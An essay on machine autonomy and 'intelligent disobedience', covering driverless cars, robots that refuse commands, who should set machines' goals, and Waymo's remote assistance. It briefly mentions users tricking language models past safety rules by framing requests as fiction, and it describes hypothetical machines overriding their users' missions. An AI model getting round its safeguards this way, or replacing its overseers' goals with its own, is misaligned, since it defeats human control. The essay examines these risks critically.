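Almost any owner would be glad, at least afterwards, that her car refused to move off with low brake pressure. She wants to arrive alive, so the refusal serves her own goals. The car needs no goals of its own to do this, only a sensor and a rule. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, ranks machine disobedience by level of autonomy, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A factory arm that stops its routine because of a faulty motor is at level 0, and Mirsky calls this only "perceived disobedience". The example at level 5 is a digital farm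 manager that switches the farm to a different type of plant, outside its original mission.

The car that finds the trip pointless is closer to the farm manager. It understands the request and could carry it out, but it rejects the purpose. People accept this from a friend, who has her own life to lead, but they have much less reason to pay for it in a car.

An owner would welcome some judgements about pointless trips. If she is going to an aquarium on a Monday, when it is closed, she would like to know before she leaves. Mirsky's five-step model for guide robots works this way. The robot keeps standing objectives, such as the safety of the person it guides, and interprets the current command. It then infers the plan behind the command and checks whether that plan conflicts with the objectives. If it does, the robot suggests an alternative, asks for clarification or, when necessary, overrides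 the command. A car that followed this model would judge the trip by the owner's purpose, not its own. It should mention the closure but still drive her there if she insists, since she may only want to look at the sea.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe five tests that Briggs and Scheutz proposed for a robot deciding whether to accept a command. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now given its other priorities, is obliged to do it by its social role, and would violate any norm by doing it. A car with faulty brakes has good reason to fail the test of physical ability. The trip to the coast in the rain passes all five, because a car's role obliges it to drive its owner around.

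Slavkovik and colleagues also propose when a user should be able to overrule a refusal. Here is their scheme applied to cars. The off-road trip and the U-turn are their own examples.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | The battery is flat | No |
| Danger to the user | The passenger accepts the risk of driving through a storm | Yes |
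| Danger to others | The brakes are faulty | No |
| Danger to the machine | The passenger wants to go off-road, which would damage the car | In an emergency |
| A legal, ethical or social norm | The passenger wants an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Efficiency | The car is due to collect someone else | In an emergency |

None of these refusals requires a machine to choose its own final goals. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically. It models a human leader and an assisting follower, such as an artificial guide dog, that can refuse harmful commands. With the right strategy, the follower can disobey and still get the pair to the goal if a safe path exists. If there is no safe path, it still prevents harm. Real streets are harder than the game because actions that are safe now may be dangerous a few seconds later.

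### Must an autonomous machine be ethical?

An owner might still want a self-governing machine if governing itself made it good. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that it would. They distinguish autonomy from mere independence of human control, which they agree is dangerous. An independent caregiver robot, for example, might put its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. Their argument for autonomy runs roughly as follows:

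1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Reasons are coherent only if the agent can rationally believe that they would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing.
4. Ethical principles, including this one, are nothing more than conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
5. Therefore, an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

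The first premise separates actions from other behaviour. A hiccup has causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason. Someone who holds her breath to stop the hiccups has causes in her brain too, but she also has a reason that helps to explain what she does. Hooker and Kim think a machine could likewise have circuits that cause its behaviour and reasons that explain it.

They call the third premise the *generalization principle*. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren on routine trips to save time. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens and the siren would no longer save time, so the reason for using it defeats itself. By contrast, the office workers in Amsterdam who lied to the Nazi police about Anne Frank's hiding place satisfied the principle. They wanted to avoid tipping off the police, and lying would have achieved this even if everyone with that reason had lied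 and the police had believed none of them.

Coherence probably does not rule out all wrongdoing. A driver who hates cyclists might want to frighten them off the roads. If every driver with that reason behaved as she does, there would be fewer cyclists, which is what she wants. Hooker and Kim would appeal to a further principle, that agents must respect one another's autonomy. If she thinks her reasons justify wrecking other people's plans, she must accept that the same reasons could justify someone else in wrecking hers, which they regard as a contradiction. However, they also say that plans are conditional. A robot that drags a pedestrian out of the path of a car does not violate her autonomy, because she planned to cross only if no car was coming. The driver could likewise plan to cycle on Sundays unless somebody who hates cyclists forces her off the road, which would be fanatical but coherent.

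Many philosophers of personal autonomy accept that a person can be what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "autonomous villain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Swaine's view that, on most accounts, autonomous people can do morally heinous things. Swaine therefore proposes "ethical autonomy", self-rule tempered by moral character. On that view, self-rule does not supply moral character, so somebody has to add it.

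Hooker and Kim can reply that the villain's behaviour is not truly autonomous, but this risks winning the argument by definition. An earlier version, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), even says that one way to settle the question of which actions are ethical is "to define it out of existence" by viewing all actions as ethical. It argues that this is reasonable if ethics rests on equal consideration for everyone. On this view, a driver who deliberately runs someone over has not performed an action, so it is hard to see why anyone should blame her more than they would for an involuntary movement such as a hiccup.

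In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) raised a related problem for theories that derive ethics from the nature of action. He imagined a "shmagent", a being that lacks the defining features of an agent but is otherwise as similar to one as possible, and asked why it should care about being an agent. Some philosophers think this objection fails. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have overestimated its force, and *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. These replies may rescue the theory, but they don't address safety, because a car driven by a shmagent can injure a pedestrian as badly as one driven by an agent.

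Even if the argument is sound, a machine's false beliefs can cause trouble. Hooker and Kim require a machine's beliefs about matters of fact to be rational, and their autonomous ambulance must be able to work out how other drivers would respond to misused sirens. But a rational belief can be false. If a brake sensor that has always been accurate fails, the car still has good grounds to believe that its brakes work. It can set off for coherent reasons and be unable to stop at the first junction. A car that is ethical in Hooker and Kim's sense still needs good sensors and maintenance.

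Someone must also verify that a given machine meets the condition. Hooker and Kim hold that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour and not a reason for it, so the machine must also produce reasons that people can test. These must be its real reasons, stated in full generality. A designer could replace the ambulance's general rule about saving time with thousands of narrow ones, each for a single route at a single hour. Each narrow rule would pass the test, because other drivers would barely notice if everyone followed it. An inspector who checked only these rules could approve an ambulance that misuses its siren all day. When a neural network makes the choice, Hooker and Kim say designers must investigate what would happen if every ambulance followed the network, though they admit that its opacity could make this difficult. Watching the machine behave well would not be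 enough either, because a bad reason may not have affected its behaviour yet.

Hooker and Kim think building a truly autonomous machine is extremely daunting and may be possible only in limited domains such as driving. Totschnig denies that a machine limited to driving could be fully autonomous. They can disagree because Hooker and Kim require an autonomous machine to form and justify its own plans, which it might do without choosing its final goals. Someone can therefore accept much of their argument and still want people to set the goals, as Bertoncini and Serafim (2023) do in *Ethical content in artificial intelligence systems*.

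### Should people keep choosing the goals?

If a car chose the goals its owner would have given it, she would gain nothing from the choice. A car that chose differently would pursue goals other than hers, possibly ones that endangered people. This is a good reason to let machines decide how to reach a goal but leave the choice of goals to humans. Mirsky's proposal starts from the same division, although it would have machines disobey more often. The machine has a lasting mission and shares its human teammates' objectives, and its designers keep ultimate control.

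The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) goes further and recommends calling robots "independent" instead of "autonomous", partly so that people do not give up responsibility for what robots do. Like SAE International, it argues that robots do not govern themselves, partly because they run on programs. Hooker and Kim would reject that reason, since causes determine human behaviour too. But people can keep control over goals without settling this dispute.

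Human control over a machine's goals isn't enough by itself. A robot that microwaves the cat to make dinner is pursuing an ordinary human goal, but its owner also needs it to respect limits on how it makes dinner, including limits she never thought to mention.

The people who choose a machine's goals may also choose badly. A car that always obeys its owner would drive into a crowd if told to. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine that always does as it is told may be unsafe. One of their examples of a safer machine is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails.

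They would still let users overrule most of the machine's refusals on legal or ethical grounds, if users first go through a structured dialogue with the machine, understand the violation and accept liability for it. This makes sense for a passenger who wants an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital. It offers much less protection against a fraudster, who has already decided to break the law and may be willing to admit that to the machine.

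A machine can refuse bad orders without governing itself, however, because its makers or the law can set the limits. Mirsky points out that such a machine disobeys its user but not its developers. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, a car that refuses to drive into a crowd is autonomous in that decision with respect to its owner, but not with respect to its manufacturer.

The manufacturer may be careless or corrupt, and a whole fleet that obeys a bad company can do more damage than one car that obeys a bad owner. Self-government would be an improvement only if the machine's values were better than those of everyone entitled to instruct it, and if people had some way of knowing this, which is again the problem of verification. Mirsky adds that users already trick language models into ignoring safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. If a machine can set aside instructions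 when it sees good reason to, a user may be able to trick it into setting aside its safeguards too. Mirsky therefore suggests a second layer of protection around the ability to disobey.

### Autonomy through interdependence

Pianca and Santucci propose a middle way for robots that live and work among people, in which a robot becomes autonomous through interdependence rather than simply by needing people less. In their proposal, the robot depends on people to learn skills and social norms, and people depend on the robot for help in situations that nobody could plan for. As the robot learns, people supervise it less and trust it with a wider range of tasks, though they never stop supervising it entirely.

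Designers would still build in a few basic rules, such as not killing or harming sentient beings. Pianca and Santucci think a complete rulebook is impossible, because moral rules sometimes conflict, vary between cultures and often go unstated until somebody breaks them. They also think a robot with a rule for everything would be merely automatic. A self-governing robot should therefore learn most norms, and when to apply them, from the people around it.

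A delivery robot could learn in this way that people on a particular street leave room for a blind neighbour, which a programmer in another country wouldn't know. But it could just as easily learn to push past her from people who do. Built-in rules against killing and harming would keep it from copying the worst behaviour, but not ordinary rudeness or prejudice, so someone would have to choose the robot's teachers or correct what it learned.

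Pianca and Santucci give the robot autonomy over means and intermediate goals, but people set its ultimate goals, so their proposal is hardly a compromise on that question. They would have humans and robots share the authority to make particular decisions, since a robot may see more accurately and a person may understand the situation better. Pianca and Santucci leave open whose decision should prevail when their decisions conflict, and whether the human must always have the last word. Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme implies that this should depend on who is in danger. An owner could insist on driving through a storm at her own risk, but she could not make the car set off with faulty brakes.

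## Why do people want machines that work without human direction?

People have good reasons to let a machine work alone, even if they keep choosing its goals. It may save labour, free its user's attention, carry people who cannot drive, go where people would be in danger, or act before a signal could reach it. Most of these benefits require a machine that works reliably without supervision, and some require one that nobody directs from moment to moment, but none requires self-government.

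### Saving labour and attention

Automation began as a way to hand people's tedious, repetitive, dirty or dangerous jobs to machines that could do them better, faster or more cheaply. Cost still matters a great deal. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that salaries are the largest cost of running systems that combine people and machines. They mention a US Navy programme based on the belief that more autonomous equipment would let large ships sail with smaller crews.

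An employer saves labour only if nobody has to watch the machine all the time. A haulage company that puts an employee in each of its ten self-driving lorries to watch the road still pays ten people, even if the lorries need no direction. It saves wages only when the lorries are reliable enough for one person to look after several of them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the driverless taxi company has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That ratio excludes the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

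Removing the driver also changes how companies use cars. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). On those empty miles, a driverless fleet's operator pays mainly for electricity and tyres, while a firm with human drivers also has to pay for their time. The driverless operator can therefore probably afford to send cars further to reach customers, although this adds traffic for everyone else on the road.

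Machines may save people less time than you would expect from the number of jobs they take over. Bradshaw and colleagues call it a myth that machines simply substitute for people, because automating part of a job changes how the remaining parts depend on one another. If robots deliver medicines in a hospital, for example, nurses no longer walk to the pharmacy, but somebody has to keep the corridors clear and unload the robot when it arrives. A robot that delivered perfectly but couldn't alert anyone when it was running late might waste much of the time it saved.

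Freeing a user's attention also depends on reliability. A driver can safely fall asleep only at SAE Level 4 or above, where the car doesn't rely on her to take over. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 motorway system brings the car to a safe stop by itself when the motorway ends and its user is asleep.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, write that people freed from driving could spend the journey as they liked, arrive less tired and stressed, and live further from work. However, these benefits require the car to do all the driving, because a commuter who has to supervise it can't use the time for other things. Santoni de Sio and Fossa cite crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles as evidence that current designs for sharing control require the driver's constant attention.

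### People who cannot drive and places where people cannot go

A blind woman cannot use a car that might need her to take over, even rarely. She needs a car that handles the fallback itself and whose operational design domain includes the places she wants to go. A taxi that works only in the city centre can't take her to visit her sister in a village outside it.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa think driverless cars could greatly help people who cannot drive because of disability or old age. Many of these people also find public transport difficult and depend on assistance that is limited and expensive, which can cut them off from friends, jobs, education and medical care. When Waymo (2026) opened its service to everyone in San Diego that October, it quoted Bob Kelly, who runs a foundation for older people there: "Transportation is the lifeline of independence for older adults." The quote comes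 from Waymo's publicity, but the point is reasonable.

Kelly means the rider's independence rather than the car's, and a taxi with a good human driver could provide that too. A driverless car improves on the taxi only if it is cheaper, easier to get, more private or safer. The passenger has no reason beyond these advantages to care whether the car drives itself.

Danger is often a reason to move the operator away from a machine without giving the machine any independence. In August 1925, an empty car drove unsteadily down Broadway in New York while a man in a second car controlled it by radio. *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015) describes this demonstration and the similar "Phantom Auto" that toured Milwaukee a year later. Newspapers concentrated on where the operator sat and wrote about the Phantom Auto as if it drove itself, although somebody was operating it the whole time.

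A remotely controlled robot in a burning building can protect its operator in the same way. Bradshaw and colleagues note that people with expert skills have been crucial to nearly all the hardest deployments, including disaster inspection robots, underwater vehicles and military drones. A robot in a dangerous place needs independence mainly when rock, water or jamming blocks the signal, or the signal takes too long to arrive.

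### How far does a machine travel while it waits for a signal?

Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal, travelling at 300,000 kilometres a second, takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way. If a rover sends a picture and an operator replies at once, the reply arrives roughly 6 to 44 minutes after the picture was sent. At 4 centimetres a second, which is about the top speed of NASA's recent rovers, the rover would travel roughly 15 to 107 metres in that time.

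Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 0.15 seconds between its cars and its American assistance centres, and 0.25 seconds for centres abroad. This calculation uses the midpoint, 0.2 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour.

| Machine | Delay | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rover, with Mars at its nearest | Round trip of about 370 seconds | About 15 metres |
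| Rover, with Mars at its farthest | Round trip of about 2,670 seconds | About 107 metres |
| Car | 0.2 seconds | 6 metres |
| Car with an assistant abroad | Round trip of 0.5 seconds | 15 metres |

The rover's delay is hundreds of times longer, but the car can travel just as far during its own delay because it moves 750 times as fast. These figures don't include the time a person needs to think. If a distant person took one second to understand the picture and respond, the car would travel another 30 metres. A driver in the car would also need time to react, but would not have the added signal delay.

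The rover can deal with the delay by stopping, because Martian rocks don't move towards it. Its operators can tell it to drive five metres, then look at the new pictures before sending the next instruction. This is slow. With Mars at its farthest, the rover would drive for about two minutes and then wait for about 44, so it would stand still for more than 95 per cent of the time. A car in fast traffic can't stop every few metres without causing a collision. Independence therefore mostly helps a rover get more done, while such a car needs it for safety.

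Some spacecraft also cannot wait for human direction. Bradshaw and colleagues describe NASA's Remote Agent Architecture, software for directing unmanned spacecraft on distant missions. Its designers wanted a spacecraft to handle urgent problems and take unexpected scientific opportunities that might pass before instructions arrived from Earth.

Signal delay is a good reason to let a machine act without direction for as long as a message takes to arrive, and the machine must be reliable enough to operate alone for that long. But delay isn't a reason to stop directing the machine altogether. Scientists on Earth can still decide which crater to visit, because that decision can wait. Waymo's remote assistants can advise a car that has stopped in front of an obstacle, since a half-second delay hardly matters when the car isn't moving.

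### Giving up control to gain control

People often hand a task to a machine to gain more control over the result. Someone who struggles to keep a room warm by adjusting the boiler by hand can install a thermostat. He can then control the temperature much better, even though he no longer decides when the boiler comes on.

Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, observes that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that the machine is taking control away. Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, quotes Di Nucci as saying that "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". Constantinescu distinguishes control over a process from control over its outcome. A thermostat owner gives up control over the process to gain control over the outcome.

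In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue that losing direct control is no reason in principle to fear machines. They think the hard part is working out how much people can safely leave to robots. Di Nucci also warns that trying to gain more control increases the risk of losing it.

A driverless taxi is harder to check and override than a thermostat. A thermostat's owner can read a thermometer and turn the heating off, but a taxi passenger usually cannot tell whether the car has correctly predicted what the cyclist ahead will do, and cannot steer around the cyclist if it hasn't.

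She does control part of the outcome. If she had asked for the station instead of the airport, the car would have gone there. She can also ask the system to stop driving, although under SAE International's scheme a Level 4 or 5 system may delay doing so. Asking it to stop does not let her correct a mistake while the car is making it.

If a self-driving car drives better than its owner, using it makes her more likely to arrive safely, but that does not mean she has more control over whether she does. Similarly, calm weather makes a ferry passenger more likely to have a smooth crossing, even though she does not control the weather.

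According to Constantinescu, Di Nucci describes successful delegation as "not having to do any direct controlling while remaining in control". To remain in control, a person presumably needs some way to notice problems and respond to them. The taxi company can do this to some extent by investigating failures, changing the software and taking cars off the road. The passenger can mostly respond only by travelling some other way next time.

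The control paradox therefore applies more to the company than to its passenger. She can go to more places if she couldn't drive before, and her trip is safer if the car is good, but she depends on the company for how the car drives. She would be in much the same position in a taxi with a human driver, except that she could tell him he is going too fast.

### What the blind passenger gains and the keen driver loses

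Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, finds that driving automation both extends and limits its users' personal autonomy. He starts from a 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles, in which experts told designers to protect people's capacity to decide about their own movements and to pursue their own idea of a good life. Fossa thinks this covers two different things: deciding for yourself how to drive, and being free to live as you choose because you can get around.

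Santoni de Sio and Fossa explain the difference using the traffic psychologist John Michon's three levels of control. Strategic control covers the decision to travel, the purpose of the trip and the route. Tactical control covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational control covers the pedals and the steering wheel. A passenger in a driverless taxi makes only the strategic decisions about whether and where to go.

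For the blind passenger, this is almost entirely a gain. She never had tactical or operational control of a car, so she loses nothing by leaving that control to a machine. If she used to plan her week around days her brother could drive her, she now has strategic control she lacked.

A man who loves driving has more to lose from a driverless car, because he already had strategic control and enjoys the rest of the driving. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that people also express their values in how they drive. He may slow down for a nervous cyclist, wave pedestrians across, or avoid a certain road to protect his privacy. In a driverless car, somebody else has decided how much space to leave the cyclist. Even a simple speed limiter could restrict his autonomy if he could not override it in an emergency.

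Fossa concludes that different cars suit the two kinds of autonomy. Conditional automation, in which a person still does some of the driving, seems better for letting people decide how to drive. Full automation is better for giving people freedom through mobility, because those who cannot drive would struggle to share control. He sees no easy way to design for both.

The conflict is less severe than this suggests, because the blind woman can take a driverless taxi while the keen driver keeps his sports car. SAE International's Level 4 also includes vehicles that a person can drive, so he could drive through the mountains and let the car handle the traffic jam on the way home. He would lose out mainly if manufacturers stopped making cars with steering wheels, or if governments banned human driving because it was more dangerous than automated driving. Either might happen, but neither follows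 from the existence of driverless cars.

Some of the decisions a driver would lose to an autonomous car were never entirely the driver's to make. Santoni de Sio and Fossa discuss a car that cannot avoid a collision and can only affect who gets hurt. Some philosophers want the car's user to choose the settings for such cases, out of respect for the user's moral autonomy. But if every user chose settings that protected passengers, cyclists might systematically face more risk without having any say. Santoni de Sio and Fossa therefore add a third kind of autonomy, people's power to influence public decisions about transport.

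The blind passenger needs that power too. A car that drives itself may still be unusable for her if carmakers design it for wealthy, able-bodied customers. The doors may unlock through a screen she cannot see, and the car may park across a busy road from where she is waiting. Santoni de Sio and Fossa think the public should be able to ask whether it needs driving automation. They recall a case from the social scientist David Collingridge, in which officials asked citizens where a new road should go but not whether they needed one.

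### How the empty driver's seat became a goal

The practical reasons support different amounts of independence for different tasks, but they don't explain why so many people treat a fully independent machine as the natural endpoint of progress. Bradshaw and colleagues say that most researchers have pursued full autonomy as a "holy grail". Researchers and their sponsors then tend to assume that more autonomy is all they need, and neglect how machines will work with people.

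The idea is older than the computers that now make it possible. In 1936, the magazine *Modern Mechanix* pictured a racing car that steered itself by following a beam of light reflected from mirrors in the track, while the driver filmed the performance. General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair showed a city of 1960 with largely automated traffic. Curved barriers kept the cars in their lanes, and radio kept them the right distance apart. About 28,000 people saw the exhibit every day.

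Stayton, who tells this history, argues that each generation imagined the driverless car in terms of its own most exciting technology, from radio to artificial intelligence. In the popular story about these designs, complete autonomy is the best future for cars, or even the only one worth discussing. He thinks real automation has always combined people and machines more than that story suggests.

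David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT who supervised Stayton's thesis, made a similar argument in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He called full autonomy a twentieth-century idea that came from industrial mechanisation and science fiction. MIT News' *Robots and us* summarises his evidence from three fields:

- **Undersea exploration.** Engineers expected fully automated submersibles to replace risky dives. As underwater communication improved, however, they found that vehicles did better with even a little contact with people.
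- **Space.** Planners first imagined the Apollo astronauts as passengers on an automated flight. In the end, the astronauts handled many critical functions, including the landings on the Moon, and the onboard computer helped them do it.
- **Aviation.** Airliners can land themselves in some circumstances, but pilots still manage the systems, make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

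Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than NASA's mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced. NASA's digital computers were flexible enough to give the astronauts a role. If he is right, more automation can be a sign of less advanced technology.

These examples show that full automation is not inevitable, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen with taxis. Apollo astronauts were on board anyway, because the purpose of the mission was to land people on the Moon. A large airliner spreads the wages of two pilots over perhaps 200 passengers. A taxi driver often carries one passenger, who doesn't want to help drive and must pay for all of the driver's time. Automation would therefore save much more labour per passenger in a taxi than in an airliner.

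### What happened to Mindell's prediction?

In 2015 Mindell predicted that the fully driverless approach Google was pursuing would not be the most successful way to automate cars. He gave technical reasons, such as the need to identify every nearby object and keep maps perfectly up to date. He also expected people to dislike handing something as basic as driving to "a big, opaque corporation". He told IEEE Spectrum that fully autonomous vehicles would appear in niches with well-controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for older people.

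The part about niches was wrong. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was providing over 400,000 rides a week by February 2026. Its service had reached 14 cities by that September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Hubbard reports state regulator's data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, its highest recorded monthly total there. These taxis work among cyclists, roadworks and delivery vans on public streets. Many people are evidently willing to ride in them, whatever they tell pollsters about driverless cars in general.

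In his technical argument, Mindell seems to have set too high a standard for driverless cars. A driverless taxi doesn't need a perfect map or a solution to every problem if it can recognise that something is wrong, stop safely and get advice.

Mindell's claim about the most successful model is harder to judge. A fleet of 3,000 cars is tiny compared with the number of cars that people still drive themselves, many of which have some driver assistance, so his preferred mixture of person and machine is still far ahead by number of vehicles. But he was also making a claim about the direction of progress, and driverless taxis, which he thought were the wrong direction, have grown quickly.

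The strongest argument for Mindell's view is that the most advanced systems still have people somewhere in the network. Waymo's human assistants respond to queries from its cars and offer advice, which the driving system can reject. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the cars depend on these assistants. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

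This supports only a weaker version of his thesis. Mindell wanted a car that "does what I want it to do, and only when I want it" and lets its user take part in the driving. A Waymo passenger can't take part, and the assistant is an employee in another building who, according to the company, doesn't drive. If any human involvement supported Mindell's thesis, no taxi service could prove him wrong, because somebody will always have to run the company.

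### Reading the levels as a ladder

Numbered levels make full autonomy look like the final step in a progression. The engineer Tom Sheridan developed a well-known scale of automation, which Mindell describes as running from 1 to 10. A planner can easily turn such a scale into a timetable, with level 6 next year and level 7 the year after.

In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. The task force, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, thought that people had misread Sheridan's levels as steps of increasing difficulty and had wrongly assumed that a vehicle operates at one level at a time. A mission involves many functions, often at once, and the way people and computers share each function can change from minute to minute.

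No single number describes how autonomous a drone is when it searches for a lost hiker. The drone keeps itself steady, its operator decides where to search, and both look for the hiker in the camera images. When the wind picks up, the operator may take over the steering but leave the software to search the images. An engineer with a plan to raise the number wouldn't know which part to improve.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. They also object that levels focus on dividing work, when many of the hardest problems are about working together. The same objections apply to Mindell's own ideal, the "perfect five" in the middle of Sheridan's scale. It is still a level, and a good mixture of human and machine may not match any single level.

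SAE International does not intend its levels of driving automation to rank systems by merit or to imply an order of deployment, and it rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and a Level 4 parking system, and its owner may use several of them on the same trip or switch them all off.

Despite the disclaimer, the names "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" make moving up the levels sound like progress. Whether a higher level is better depends on who is in the car. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters greatly to a blind passenger, who can't take over driving as Level 3 requires, while a keen driver may be happiest at Level 0.

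### Robot autonomy as a European policy vision

Governments and industry have also promoted autonomy as a goal. In *Mind the gaps! EU and the makings of robot autonomy*, Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues studied policy papers, research agendas and legal proposals from the European Union's robotics programmes, mostly from 2005 to 2012. Companies founded a European robotics platform in 2005 with the European Commission's support. At its launch, Commissioner Viviane Reding said robotics would help with economic growth, an ageing population and security.

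The platform published a research agenda in 2009, after a project with 125 partners. It named industry as the main driver and recommended keeping ethical, legal and social issues from becoming "barriers". In a 2012 manifesto, a group of academic researchers called Robot Companions for Citizens described European welfare as under threat and called for a new class of machines to help. The group considered existing robots' inability to work in the real world without strict limits a bottleneck to developing autonomous ones.

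Rommetveit and colleagues think these plans contain a contradiction. Their supporters wanted machines that learn and adapt in order to gain more control over how European society develops. But the more autonomous such machines become, the harder they are to understand and control. Di Nucci would presumably reply that people can give up control over a process to gain control over its outcome. That reply works only if somebody can tell whether people got the outcome they wanted, which is much harder for "sustainable welfare" than for room temperature.

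The study cannot show that the robots would have failed to help anyone, and its documents are too old to describe European policy today. But it gives good reason to think that the planners started with the machine rather than with what people needed. An older person who has trouble getting to the doctor might benefit from a driverless car, a better bus service or a doctor who makes home visits. Planners who begin by asking how to make robots autonomous are likely to consider only the car.

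## How much human help do driverless cars and robots still use?

Driverless taxis and delivery robots do nearly all of their own driving, but the companies that run them still pay people to clean them, answer their queries and collect them when they break down. The companies publish some figures on this help and keep others secret, so it is hard to tell how much of it the machines need. The published figures can also give very different impressions of the same trip.

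### What happens when a driverless taxi gets stuck?

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work, and their replies are unusually detailed. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, limits its staff to giving information and advice, as Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a similar arrangement for taxis. Suppose a Waymo car turns into a street where a removal van is blocking its lane. Roughly the following happens:

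1. The driving system detects a situation that it cannot interpret with confidence. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help even when they could proceed, as an extra check.
2. The car sends a request, and software passes it to a free assistant with the right training. The car stays in charge of the driving and keeps looking for its own solution.
3. The assistant examines the scene and answers a question or suggests a path around the van. On average, the car has its reply within "a matter of seconds", and the assistant becomes free for the next request.
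4. The driving system compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.
5. If the car has crashed or cannot continue, a specialist team in the United States takes over the case. Its members talk to the rider and the police, and arrange a tow if the car needs one.

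According to Waymo, the great majority of requests don't go beyond the second step, because the car solves the problem before anyone replies. If the car loses its connection, it should find a safe place to pull over. Aurora's lorries should do the same when nobody answers.

The fourth step offers less protection than it seems to, because although a car can check whether a suggested path is clear of cyclists, it is much less able to check the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

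### Advising a car or driving it from a distance

All of this counts as remote assistance as long as the car itself steers, brakes and accelerates. The companies' letters to the senator show that they differ in how close they let their staff come to remote driving.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | No |
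| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | No, though a tool can prompt a stopped car to creep forward |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and nudge it forwards or backwards | Yes, as a last resort |

Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. This would be very close to remote driving, though Waymo does not call it that. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

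Tesla's operators can take direct control only once the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and cannot drive it faster than 10 miles an hour. The low limit makes sense because of signal delay. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but at 10 miles an hour a car travels only about 1.3 metres in that time.

Tesla says in its letter that it allows remote driving so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it. A company that forbids remote driving may look more committed to autonomy but may have to send more people out to its cars.

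Waymo also contrasts itself with unnamed American and Chinese companies that use remote driving. Waymo is a competitor and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence about how much help Chinese robotaxis need.

### Waymo's fleet and its assistants

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) counted 15 cities with Waymo cars in August, while Compton counted 14 in September.

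In February, Waymo had 70 assistants on duty, or one for every 43 cars. About half of Waymo's assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown by a third, so the ratio may have changed.

A ratio based on people on duty understates the size of the workforce. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. If each assistant works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs about 294 assistants, or one for every ten cars in the February fleet.

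The same figures show that at 400,000 rides a week, Waymo had roughly 106 seconds of assistants' time available for each ride, including the time they spent waiting for requests. The average ride therefore used at most that much remote help. Some rides surely used much more and others none, but on average the assistants cannot have been doing anything like a taxi driver's work.

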